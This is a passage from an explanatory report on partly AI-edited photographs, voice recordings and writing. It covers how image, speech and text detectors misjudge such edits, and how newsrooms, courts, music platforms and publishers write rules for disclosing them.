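| ResNet50 | Heavy reshaping of the face | 27.1% | 31.6% |
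| ResNet50 | Heavy eye enlargement | 27.1% | 33.6% |

Heavy skin smoothing caused more errors in ResNet50 than enlarging the eyes did, although bigger eyes arguably change a person's appearance more. The same smoothing filter made AlexNet much more likely to flag a face and VGG19 slightly less likely to. All three networks also did badly on unedited faces, so the results are a poor guide to the error rates of newer detectors.

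Concas and colleagues ran a second test on morphs, pictures that blend two people's faces so that, for example, both can pass a border check with one passport. VGG19 flagged 18.1 per cent of genuine portraits before smoothing and 90 per cent after even the lightest smoothing. Concas and colleagues call this "expected and desirable", because a filter is a manipulation. A passport office might agree, since it wants an untouched portrait, but for someone posting a holiday picture it would be a false accusation.

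Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Real or Fake* that detectors should do more than label a picture "fake". Their system sorts pictures into four classes: camera photographs, AI-retouched photographs, photographs with locally changed content, and wholly generated images. One part looks for traces of the camera and of processing, and another represents what the scene contains. The system did better overall than the other detectors in their comparison. But the pictures in different classes came partly from different collections, so it may have learned to recognise the collections. Its "retouched" class covers changes such as a blurred background or a different colour temperature, which are easier to call harmless than a slimmed waist.

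Detectors can also react to processing that no viewer would notice. Many AI editors pass the whole picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, even if the user changes only one corner. This slightly alters the picture's fine texture. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, put real photographs through this step without editing them, and one detector flagged 91 per cent as fake. Replacing the AI-painted content with real content changed that detector's rate by only about one percentage point.

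Other detectors, trained on generated images, flagged only 15 to 25 per cent of such rebuilt photographs in tests by Pandey (*Déjà VAE*, 2026), while the best detectors trained to recognise rebuilding flagged 98 per cent. Two detectors can therefore give opposite verdicts on an unedited photograph, depending on what they were trained to find. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (*TGIF2*, 2026) assembled 271,000 partly repainted images and found that AI upscaling also makes forensic tools less reliable. Detectors built for wholly synthetic images usually give one score per picture, so they do not show which part was changed.

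The best evidence on edits that change a photograph's meaning comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026). *WildAIGC-Bench* tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The team also had the original photographs for 20 of the edits, and in 17 of these pairs most detectors accepted both versions as real. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a picture that was submitted as proof that somebody had cleared a fire hazard. No detector told the edited picture from the original.

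The ten conventional image detectors caught 28 per cent of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the genuine ones. If a picture desk received 1,000 photographs, ten of them altered with AI, a detector with those rates would flag about three of the ten and roughly 115 genuine pictures. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model and the best performer overall, would flag six of the ten and about 16 genuine pictures.

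General-purpose models did better partly because they can draw on captions, visible watermarks and knowledge of events. The Chinese model Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. The reasons in its output were that the letters and flames were irregular and that the sign had survived the wildfire. Checking a picture against known events is closer to judging its meaning than anything the other detectors do, but it doesn't help with a street or shopfront the model has no information about.

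### Test edits 2, 3 and 4 in the newsroom and the courtroom

The agencies' rules forbid removing a passer-by (edit 2), whatever story the picture illustrates and whether the editor uses the Clone Stamp or generative fill. A court would presumably want the original too, since the edited photograph no longer shows everyone who was in the square. A detector would be a weak safeguard, judging by the vanished vehicles.

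Slimming a face or body (edit 3) breaks the agencies' rules however slight the change, because it alters the content of the photograph. Unlike the EU's guidelines on labels, the agencies' rules have no exception for cosmetic adjustments. In court, the edit would matter most when the person's body is evidence, for instance in a claim about an injury or weight loss. The tests of beauty filters suggest that a detection result would depend more on which detector is used than on the edit.

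Newsrooms and courts differ most from the EU's marking rule in how they treat the sharpened face (edit 4). Read literally, the rule exempts sharpening. A news agency may lightly sharpen a whole picture by traditional means, but should reject features that a model invented. A court following the reasoning in Puloka would also exclude the face, unless forensic analysts came to accept the method. Both the agency and the court would accept the blurred original, and the court could also admit a nearest-neighbour enlargement, which shows each recorded pixel as a visible block.

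## Voice enhancement, voice cloning and speech detectors

Just as software can sharpen a face, it can turn a muffled interview into a clean voice speaking the same words. The result may contain none of the sound the microphone recorded.

### What the software replaces

A conventional noise filter only turns down parts of the recorded sound. If a hum has a strength of 40 and the filter multiplies it by 0.1, a strength of 4 remains. The filter may also remove some of the speech, but whatever is left came from the microphone.

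In re-synthesis, one network turns the noisy recording into a compact description of the speech sounds, their timing and the speaker's voice, and another generates a new recording from that description. The words may be identical, but the software has generated every audio sample itself. It has to guess any syllable that noise drowned out, so listeners may hear a clear "fifty" where the speaker said "fifteen".

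Neural codecs, a newer kind of audio compression, also rebuild speech. They reduce it to a sequence of codes, and a network generates the sound again from those codes. Many speech editors use neural codecs, so when a user changes one word, the software may rebuild every other word too.

| Edit | What remains of the original | What the software supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Noise removal with a filter | The recorded speech, minus some frequencies | Nothing |
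| Re-synthesis of a poor recording | The words, timing and character of the voice | All the sound |
| Accent conversion | The words and roughly the same voice | All the sound, with new pronunciation and intonation |
| Correction of single sounds | Nearly everything | A few vowels or consonants |
| Dubbing in the speaker's own voice | The character of the voice | The same message in another language |
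| New words in a cloned voice | The character of the voice | The words and the sound |

A re-synthesised interview may mislead nobody, while a well-dubbed one, with no more new sound, can persuade viewers that a politician speaks fluent Spanish.

### The Hungarian in *The Brutalist*

Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones speak some of their lines in *The Brutalist* in Hungarian. They worked with a dialect coach, and the production team then tried replacing some of the Hungarian with other actors' voices, according to Michigan Public's *Why an acting voice coach isn't angry* (2025). Finally, the team used software from Respeecher, a Ukrainian company. The film's editor, Dávid Jancsó, a native Hungarian speaker, supplied the correct sounds, and the software produced them in the actors' voices.

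Accounts differ in how extensive they make the edit sound. The director, Brady Corbet, said the team had refined "certain vowels and letters" and left the English dialogue alone, according to The A.V. Club's *Brady Corbet says The Brutalist's AI usage was done with "utmost respect for the craft"*. Respeecher (2025) describes polishing a few difficult vowels. But PC Gamer's *Film director clarifies that historical epic The Brutalist did use AI* quotes Jancsó as saying, "Most of their Hungarian dialogue has a part of me talking in there." These accounts are compatible, since one corrected vowel per line would put Jancsó in most of the lines. Respeecher had a reason to play the edit down, though, because some people wanted the film disqualified from awards.

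Everyone whose voice went into the software agreed to it. PC Gamer reports that Brody and Jones willingly provided recordings of their voices, as Jancsó did.

Jancsó wanted the dialogue to be so good that "not even locals will spot any difference", according to the University of Melbourne's *When does an actor stop, and AI begin?*. For cinema audiences this is part of the fiction, like a painted set, but awards voters judge the actor. A voter who admired Brody's accent may have credited him with sounds that came from Jancsó. Corbet explained the edit after Brody had won a Golden Globe but before he won the Oscar.

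### Call centres and speech loss

Accent conversion works during a live phone call. TELUS Digital, which runs call centres, shifts its agents' pronunciation towards standard North American or British English while keeping the underlying voice, according to HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'*. The French company Teleperformance uses software from the start-up Sanas. Teleperformance's deputy chief executive said that customers sometimes found Indian agents hard to understand, according to a press report quoted in Language Log's *A new voice morphing application*. TechSpot describes software that transcribes the agent's speech, then synthesises it again with different sounds, stress and intonation. If that is right, the caller hears the agent's words entirely as synthetic speech.

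CX Today's *12 of the Top 20 Customer Service BPOs* reports that most of the largest customer service outsourcing companies modify their agents' accents. Sanas' users report a 17 per cent rise in the share of calls that lead to sales. The figure comes from the vendor, but if it is even roughly right, changing an accent affects what customers do even though the words stay the same.

When software changes a call-centre agent's accent, a caller may conclude that the agent is in the same country. This hardly matters to somebody who only wants a refund, but it could matter to a bank customer who cares where staff handle their data. Call centres also train agents to sound American, which can mislead callers in the same way. Callers have had little chance of finding out about the software, as Teleperformance had not revealed which of its clients used it when heise online's *AI helps call center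 employees to speak without an accent* appeared.

Consent is less straightforward here than in the film, because an actor can bargain over a performance, while an agent who objects to the software may have to look for another job. Sanas says it wants to reduce accent discrimination, and its co-founder told CX Today that agents receive less abuse. That benefits them, though the software achieves it by hiding the accent from callers who dislike it. Deccan Herald notes that people may feel such tools detract from workers' cultural identities.

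People who have lost the ability to speak can use a clone of their former voice, built from old recordings, to say whatever they type. All the sound is synthetic, but the listener is right about whose words they are, which matters most. If the person chose the clone, consent is clear too. The European Commission's list of exemptions from marking includes such custom voices.

### How to read a detector's error rate

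A speech detector gives each recording a score, and the person running it chooses a threshold above which a recording counts as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings. At one threshold, the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it flags. Researchers usually report this share, called the equal error rate. A detector with an equal error rate of 2 per cent misses two fakes in 100 and wrongly flags two genuine recordings in 100 at that threshold, while one with a rate of 50 per cent does no better than guessing.

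*AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) explains that the figure makes detectors look better than they would be in use. Researchers choose the best threshold for each collection of recordings after seeing the correct labels, but a newsroom has to pick one threshold in advance and use it on everything.

### Genuine speech that detectors flag

Zhu and colleagues therefore used a fixed threshold when they ran a widely used detector on 31 collections of recordings. Its developers had trained it on a collection from 2019, and it was right more than 90 per cent of the time on the standard tests. It did much worse on genuine speech that software or equipment had processed:

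| What happened to the genuine speech | Share wrongly flagged as fake |
|---|---|
| Enhancement with one of five methods | 82% |
| Rebuilding by a vocoder, first collection | 98% |
| Rebuilding by a vocoder, second collection | 90% |
| Playing through a loudspeaker and recording again | 91% |

A vocoder is the part of a speech generator that turns an intermediate description into sound. In these tests it received descriptions of real recordings, so the speaker, words and delivery stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues think the detector probably uses traces of the vocoder as a shortcut to recognise fakes. That shortcut is effectively a tool-based rule, because it shows that a certain kind of software produced the sound, but not whether anybody really said the words.

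Ordinary telephone compression caused few problems, probably because the detector had been trained on similar distortions. But accuracy fell sharply on a collection that combined several kinds of compression with neural codecs. This was one fairly old detector, so the percentages don't apply to every product, but it isn't the only one with this weakness.

*What Counts as Real?*, by Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm (2026), distinguishes whether a person spoke the words from whether software processed the recording afterwards. The team took 2,575 audiobook clips and matching synthetic clips from an existing collection of deepfakes, and processed both with software that made voices breathy or creaky and with software that restored sound quality. A large recent detector that had been trained on the breathy and creaky voices recognised only 12 per cent of the restored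 human speech as genuine. When the team added restored speech to its training data, the figure rose to 88 per cent. Detectors can therefore learn to accept human speech processed by a particular enhancement tool, but developers have to include that tool's output in the training data, and new tools appear constantly.

The team also trained a version with four classes, which combine human or synthetic with processed or unprocessed. In one test on 2,000 processed human recordings, it classified every one as processed but labelled 683 as synthetic. If a report showed the two results separately, an editor could trust the finding about processing and be cautious about the finding on whether the voice was human.

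### One replaced word

The *PartialEdit* collection by Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) is close to test edit 6. It starts with recordings of 108 people reading sentences. A language model changed one word, or occasionally two, in each transcript, so that "Please call Stella" became "Please ignore Stella". Four speech editors then generated the new word in the speaker's voice. Because the editors also rebuilt the rest of the sentence, the team cut out the new word and pasted it into the original recording.

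A detector trained on an older collection of partly faked speech had an equal error rate of 23.7 per cent on these recordings. Training on PartialEdit reduced the rate to 2.1 per cent. A version trained on sentences straight from the speech editors, without the pasting, had an error rate of 0.1 per cent on sentences of that kind but 27.6 per cent on pasted ones. It seems to have relied largely on traces that the codec leaves throughout the sentence. Pasting, which a forger can do with ordinary audio software, removes these traces from everything but the new word.

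Codec traces also make it harder for programs to locate an edit. One program had an error rate of 3.6 per cent when the rest of the sentence was untouched, but 47.1 per cent when a codec had rebuilt the rest, so the program could barely distinguish the changed word from the words around it. Cleaning up a genuine interview could plausibly hide a cloned word in the same way.

Short edits are hard to detect even when they are harmless. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues replaced a tenth of the speech in some recordings with a processed version of the same words. Their detector, trained only on wholly processed recordings, had an error rate of 47 to 48 per cent when detecting whether any processing had taken place.

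Newer programs find replaced words well if they were trained on edits made with the same speech editors. In November 2026 Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization*, reported an equal error rate of 2.2 per cent for the better of their two programs, measured over steps of 160 milliseconds. For one of the two speech editors, their other program's error rate was 3.7 per cent for substitutions and 10.4 per cent for deletions. They have not established why, but it may be because a deletion leaves no new word to find. A deletion can still change the meaning as much as any replacement, since deleting "not" reverses a sentence.

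The meaning of the new word, by contrast, hardly affected the results. With the same program and speech-editing software, the error rate was 3.5 per cent when the new word had the opposite meaning and 3.6 per cent when it had a similar one. The program is about as likely to detect "big" changed to "large" as "happy" changed to "sad", so an editor cannot judge from its result whether the change matters.

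Even a low error rate produces many false alarms in a long recording. An hour-long interview contains 900 four-second clips. If one contains a cloned word and the detector has an equal error rate of 2.1 per cent, it will probably flag that clip along with about 19 genuine ones. A flag on its own therefore proves little, but the detector would save work, because somebody could listen to just those 20 clips and ask the speaker about them. The calculation also assumes that the forger used a speech editor like those the detector was trained on. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a survey, describes unseen methods of generating speech as the hardest problem in the field.

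### Credits for parts of a song

The music industry has tried to describe partial use of AI instead of detecting it. Spotify called the use of AI in music "a spectrum, not a binary", and in September 2025 it backed a disclosure standard from DDEX, which sets the data formats that record companies use to send releases to streaming services.

DDEX's *Electronic Release Notification Message Suite* has separate fields for whether generative AI made all or part of a recording and all or part of each person's contribution. Sound Credit (2026), which sells software for managing credits, gives the possible values as "All", "Partly" and "None". If a woman sings over drums that a model generated, the recording is "Partly", the drums are "All" and her vocal is "None". Sound Credit doesn't count noise reduction or pitch correction as an AI contribution, because they refine a performance the artist gave.

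The middle value, "Partly", is very broad. LabelGrid's *XML reference*, a guide for people who distribute music, uses it both for minor AI assistance and for songs that a model mostly made. Under Spotify's guidance for the test version of its AI credits, which began in 2026, music providers can credit AI only if it generated the whole of a role, such as the vocals. A singer who used a clone of her own voice to repair one line would be "Partly" in the DDEX data and have no AI credit on Spotify. Disclosure is also optional, and Spotify warns that a missing credit doesn't mean a song was made without AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits*.

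Apple Music uses a tag if AI made a "material portion" of the recording, composition, artwork or video, as Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* reports. Record labels and distributors decide what is material.

IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026) describes two simpler labels for whole tracks, which trade bodies proposed in July 2026. "AI-Assisted" means that people sang the lead vocal and played the main instruments, and AI supplied some other expressive elements. "AI-Generated" covers tracks made wholly from a prompt and tracks by a human band with an AI lead singer. Fans will understand these labels faster than a list of credits, but the labels put that band in the same category as someone who typed one sentence.

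Spotify then added a yes-or-no label, "AI Personas", for profiles whose artist is not a real person. Carman (2026) reports in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* that Spotify will recommend these artists' songs only to listeners who ask for them. Spotify reasons that musicians use AI to varying degrees, but whether a profile represents an actual human has a clear answer.

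Role-by-role credits would suit podcasts and documentaries. A credit such as "Interviewee's voice: partly AI-generated" would give listeners more information than a general AI label, and Content Credentials could add the start and end times of the altered section. As with the music credits, accuracy would depend on the honesty of whoever filled in the form.

### Test edits 5 and 6 under the four tests

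A tool-based rule requires a label for both noise reduction (edit 5) and the cloned word (edit 6) if they are made with AI. An amount-based rule requires one for noise reduction but would almost certainly miss the cloned word. Under a meaning-based rule, noise reduction needs no label unless the software changes a word, as with "fifteen" and "fifty". An audience-based rule can be stricter, depending on who is listening. Podcast listeners mostly want to follow the conversation, but a jury deciding whether a caller sounded drunk needs the slurring and hesitation that re-synthesis may smooth away.

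A meaning-based rule covers the cloned word if it changes what the speaker said. An audience-based rule usually covers it too, because people who hear a recorded interview, unlike film audiences, assume that the speaker said every word.

A newsroom that relied on an older detector could easily flag the cleaned interview and pass the one with the cloned word.

None of the four tests considers whether the speaker consented, which matters more when cloning a voice than when removing dust spots. Spotify allows a clone of an artist's voice only if the artist has authorised it. This rule protects the artist but does not ensure that listeners know the voice is cloned. A clearly labelled clone can still wrong a speaker who never agreed to it.

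## AI-assisted writing, its detectors and disclosure rules

A comma a model adds to a text is identical to one a person types, so any trace of AI editing lies in the choice and order of the words. With a re-synthesised voice, analysts can at least look for sound that no microphone recorded.

Suppose a parent writes this to a local newspaper:

> The council closed the swimming pool in March and nobody told the schools. My daughters class had there lessons on a Tuesday, so now they sit in the library and does worksheets. I asked the office when it will open and they said they don't know.

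A chatbot that corrects only the grammar changes three of the 46 words and adds two commas:

> The council closed the swimming pool in March, and nobody told the schools. My daughter's class had their lessons on a Tuesday, so now they sit in the library and do worksheets. I asked the office when it will open, and they said they don't know.

If the parent asks for a rewrite instead, most of the wording is new:

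> The council closed the local swimming pool in March without informing schools. My daughter's class used to have swimming lessons every Tuesday, and now spends that time doing worksheets in the library. When I contacted the council, staff could not say when the pool would reopen.

The rewrite may also contain an error, since the parent could have meant the school office.

A detector that labels text only as "human" or "AI" can't classify the corrected letter accurately. The parent supplied all the facts and chose 43 of the 46 words, but a model produced the version that the newspaper receives. The label "human" omits the model's work, while "AI" implies that the parent didn't write the letter.

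Assigning each word to an author only works when a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) point out in *EditLens* that in a paraphrase the person supplies the content and the model the wording, so every sentence mixes the two contributions. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) therefore ask separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*.

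Definitions differ on how much AI editing it takes for a human text to count as AI prose. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model, including texts in which the model changed about 2 per cent of the words. The commercial detector Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. Because of this difference, Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on edited texts.

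### How detectors treat light polishing

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested 12 detectors on human writing that AI had polished. They took 300 texts that people had written before chatbots became common, 50 each from blogs, emails, news reports, game reviews, scientific abstracts and speeches. Five language models polished each text in 11 ways. Four prompts asked for a degree of polishing, from "extremely minor" to "major", and seven asked the model to edit a fixed share of the words, from 1 to 75 per cent. Saha and Feizi discarded versions whose meaning had changed too much, which left about 14,700.

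The table compares untouched texts with "extremely minor" polishing by Llama 2, the model whose edits detectors flagged most often.

| Detector | Untouched texts flagged as AI | Lightly polished texts flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 42.6% |
| ZeroGPT | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| GLTR | 6.8% | 52.3% |
| GPTZero | 7.5% | 64.7% |

A teacher using these products would probably have seen fewer flags, because Saha and Feizi counted even very low scores as "AI". They set each threshold at the value that best separated 300 human texts from 300 AI texts, which was 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also didn't always keep to minor changes. When GPT-4o made "extremely minor" edits, about a fifth of the distinct words in the original and edited versions appeared in only one of them, which is a lot for a grammar correction.

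The comparison between light and heavy polishing depends less on these choices, and its results are just as poor. RoBERTa-Large, an older detector, flagged 47.7 per cent of texts with minor polishing and 52 per cent of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 10 per cent of texts whether the prompt asked the AI to change 1 per cent of the words or 75 per cent. A flag from either detector is therefore almost no help in judging how much the AI did.

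Detectors' flagging rates also vary by type of text. After extremely minor polishing, detectors flagged 33 to 56 per cent of speeches, depending on the polishing model, but only 16 to 31 per cent of scientific abstracts.

Detectors also misclassify some lightly polished Arabic text. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o, used as a detector, recognised 99.2 per cent of unpolished Arabic articles as human-written. That fell to 95.3 per cent after Llama 3 had polished a tenth of each article and to 87 per cent after it had polished a quarter.

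### EditLens and the amount of editing

Thai and colleagues built EditLens to estimate how much AI editing a text has received. They had three language models edit human texts from before the release of chatbots, using 303 instructions, and calculated how much each edited version differed from its source. They then trained a model to predict the size of that difference from the edited version alone, because a teacher or editor normally doesn't have the source.

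They tried two ways of calculating the distance. One converts each whole text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the angle between the two embeddings. The other, which they call soft n-grams, calculates the share of short phrases in the edited text that have nearly the same meaning as a phrase in the source.

The parent's letter shows why the match has to be soft. Ignoring punctuation, the corrected version contains 45 two-word phrases, and 39 of them appear word for word in the original, so exact matching would count 13 per cent of the letter as changed. Soft matching would probably match "daughter's class" to "daughters class", and the other corrections to their original wording, giving a score close to zero. The rewritten letter would score much higher, because phrases such as "as a result" have no counterpart in the original.

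To check these numbers against human judgement, Thai and colleagues recruited three people who read a lot of AI text. Each saw 100 source texts, every one with two AI-edited versions of similar length, and chose the version with more AI editing. The researchers then treated the formula as a fourth judge and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.67 for the embeddings and 0.66 for soft n-grams, which is moderate agreement, though the panel was very small. The judges compared only the amount of editing, so the result doesn't show whether a higher score means a more misleading text.

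EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent for GPTZero and 73 per cent for Pangram, which at that time sorted texts into only two categories. Some of the advantage comes from EditLens having been trained on edits of the same general kind as those in the test. It did somewhat worse on emails, which were not in its training data, and on text from an unfamiliar model. Three of its four creators worked for Pangram Labs, the company that sells Pangram.

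Thai and colleagues ran the test that most closely matches correcting grammar (test edit 7) and rewriting an article (test edit 8). They applied nine standard instructions from the writing assistant Grammarly to 197 human-written texts. EditLens gave its lowest scores to texts edited with "Fix any mistakes" and its highest to those edited with requests for a summary or more detail. Its scores usually fell after people revised AI-written text, so it also distinguished AI editing from editing in general.

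Pangram has since adopted the technique. According to its *Model card* (2026) for version 3.3, a score up to 0.25 means human, 0.25 to 0.5 lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 moderately AI-assisted, and anything higher AI. This commercial rule is based on the amount of AI involvement, so it suits the corrected letter much better than a yes-or-no verdict, provided that the person reading the detector's report doesn't treat the score as one.

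### Tests from 2026

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash refine 642 published scientific abstracts. They counted a score of 0.5 or more from Pangram 3.2 or GPTZero as a flag. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After refinement, Pangram flagged 64 per cent of that group and GPTZero 38 per cent. Among refined abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80 and 49 per cent.

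When Gemini instead wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram flagged about 97 per cent of them. A researcher who polishes an abstract with AI would therefore usually get the same verdict as one who has a model write it. The polishing prompts asked for better prose with at least some changes. That is more than grammar correction and closer to a light version of test edit 8, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the detectors would flag the parent's corrected letter.

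One reason for such confusion may be that AI editing and AI generation change word use in different ways. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human texts with AI-generated ones and with 273,420 AI-edited ones. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than human texts and used words more evenly. Edited texts had only slightly more varied vocabulary than their sources and used words less evenly. A detector trained to recognise generated text could therefore miss editing or misjudge its extent.

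Texts that mix human and AI writing can also be harder to judge than texts written entirely by one or the other. To build the test collection OpAI-Bench, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite human documents in eight steps, each affecting more sentences than the last. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, then labelled every sentence as human or AI. On student essays it was right for 91 per cent of sentences in the originals, 63 per cent when AI had rewritten half of them and 75 per cent when it had rewritten three quarters. But the halfway step shortened sentences in every text, so the drop may be due as much to the kind of edit as to the even mixture.

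Finding the edited words would give a teacher something to discuss with a student. *MixDetect*, which the first section used for its measure of editing, does this fairly well. Given one edited word and one untouched word, it scores the edited word higher about 88 per cent of the time. The scores can help a teacher decide where to look, but they are too unreliable to justify accusing anyone over a single sentence.

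The surrounding text can also change how a detector classifies a sentence. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes small trials in which Pangram 4.1 put sentences in a different category after only the text around them had changed. The trials were too few to give an error rate.

The strongest recent results come from general-purpose models. In tests by Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI prose in 81 per cent of texts that combined human ideas with AI wording, and attributed the ideas to a person in 99 per cent of them. The label "human ideas, AI prose" would accurately describe the rewrite of the parent's letter, but it would overstate the model's part in the corrected version.

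### Writers with English as a second language

Early detectors relied heavily on perplexity, a measure of how improbable each word is according to a language model. Both AI text and the writing of people with a limited English vocabulary tend to consist of probable words. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes the best-known study of the problem, first published in 2023. In it, seven detectors wrongly classified as AI-written more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

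Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, responded that its product showed a significant gap only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The paper reports that evidence of a similar bias against autistic writers is only anecdotal so far.

The two groups of writers in the TOEFL comparison differed in age and subject as well as language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this weakness by comparing each of 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, obtained from an academic editing service, with a version corrected by a native speaker. For the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before most people had access to chatbots, the share wrongly flagged ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across 13 detectors.

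After human correction, the share of manuscripts flagged by Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent, while the share flagged by another detector, MAGE, fell from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent. A professional editor who uses no AI can thus make a manuscript look more or less like AI writing, depending on the detector. Park and colleagues tested only free detectors, so the percentages don't apply to commercial ones such as Pangram or GPTZero. They also had no native speakers for comparison, and one of the researchers works for the editing service.

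Pangram reports that version 3.3 produces fewer false positives on non-native writing but slightly more on human texts that have gone through Google Translate, which many non-native writers use.

### Ten thousand essays

A university receives 10,000 essays. Students wrote 9,000 of them without AI, and a chatbot wrote the other 1,000. The detector catches 97 per cent of the chatbot's essays, or 970, which is about what the best ones achieved in Desai and colleagues' tests. The number of honest students it flags depends on the false positive rate:

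| False positive rate | Honest students flagged | Share of all flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | About 1 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 90 | 8% |
| 8% | 720 | 43% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 82% |

The top and third rows are close to measured rates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two detectors on 20,100 web pages from a period when machine-written text should have been very rare. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, and a free detector flagged 1,593. The bottom row resembles the results for the TOEFL essays.

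The share of wrong flags also depends on how many students cheat. If the chatbot had written only 100 of the 10,000 essays, a detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would flag 97 of those and 99 honest ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

A claim of no false positives needs a large sample to support it. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero both classified all 200 human texts correctly. But a detector with a true false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent would still make no errors on a sample of 200 about one time in 20, and it would wrongly flag 135 of 9,000 students. The test by Desai and colleagues is stronger evidence, since Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human texts and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. The researchers had left out texts that weren't in English and any whose human authorship they doubted, so student essays may be harder to classify.

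With rates that low, students who wrote without any AI have little to fear from the best detectors, but students who used AI as an editor face a higher risk. Suppose that 3,000 of the 9,000 honest students had asked a chatbot to polish their essays, which their course allowed. At the lowest rate in Karr and colleagues' test, 37.6 per cent, a detector would flag 1,128 of them, more than the 970 chatbot-written essays it caught. The test used abstracts rather than essays, and pure grammar correction would lead to fewer flags. Still, a published false positive rate for untouched text doesn't measure the risk to this group, which is probably growing.

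Whether those 1,128 flags are mistakes depends on the course's rules. If the course bans all AI, they are correct. Karr and colleagues recommend treating a detector's score as weak evidence and looking at drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation.

### Why the amount of editing is not deception

If a student asks a chatbot for a thesis, three arguments and their order, then writes the essay in her own words, the essay contains no AI prose. Desai and colleagues tested texts of this kind, and Pangram 4.1 classified 96 per cent as human, which is correct for the wording. If the course assesses original argument, she has deceived her teacher more seriously than a dyslexic student who develops his own argument and has a chatbot reword the whole essay, but a rule based on the amount of AI text would penalise only the dyslexic student.

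Measures of AI editing can miss deletions. Thai and colleagues note that shortening a text leaves its soft n-gram score unchanged, because every remaining phrase still has a match in the source. *MixDetect* has no labels for deleted words, since they do not appear in the finished text. If an AI editor cuts the final sentence of a medical report, which says that two patients died, both measures can record no editing there.

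Whether an AI edit misleads also depends on what readers expect. Few customers assume that a company's director personally wrote every sentence of the annual newsletter, so a complete AI rewrite misleads hardly anyone. Readers of a personal apology do expect the writer to have chosen the words.

### Four sets of written rules

Amazon, English Wikipedia and the large machine learning conference ICML have written rules on AI-assisted text. The table shows how each treats the two text edits. ICML has two policies for its peer reviews, the reports researchers write on each other's papers.

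| Rule | Nearest of the four tests | Correcting grammar (edit 7) | Rewriting paragraph by paragraph (edit 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, for self-published books | Tool-based, but only for who created the text | No disclosure | Probably no disclosure if the author wrote the original |
| ICML Policy A | Tool-based | Allowed with an ordinary grammar checker, banned with a chatbot | Banned |
| ICML Policy B | Meaning-based | Allowed | Probably allowed if the reviewer's points stay the same |
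| English Wikipedia | Tool-based, with a meaning-based exception | Allowed on an editor's own writing | Banned |

None of these rules sets a permitted amount of AI editing, so a Pangram score of 0.4 doesn't settle whether anyone has broken them.

Under the rule quoted in *Amazon KDP AI content guidelines*, authors who publish their own books through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing must tell the company about any AI-generated text, images or translations when they publish or republish a book. The rule doesn't require them to tell readers. They also don't have to report AI-assisted content, which is work they created themselves and then improved with AI tools. Amazon holds them responsible for checking both kinds of content.

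Amazon's disclosure rule depends on who wrote the first version. According to Publishers Lunch, a text that AI created remains AI-generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". An author who rewrites almost every sentence of a chatbot's draft must therefore report it. An author whose own draft was rewritten just as heavily by a chatbot can probably call the book AI-assisted, though both books may contain similar shares of AI prose. The distinction makes more sense as a rule about ideas, since the plot and argument usually come from whoever wrote the first draft, but Amazon doesn't describe it that way in its guidelines.

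Under Amazon's rule, an author who has AI translate her own novel must report the translation, whereas the EU's marking rule exempts translation.

The academic editing service in Park and colleagues' study lets its editors use AI to catch objective errors, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, but not to paraphrase. The rule depends on the kind of edit rather than on who wrote the first version.

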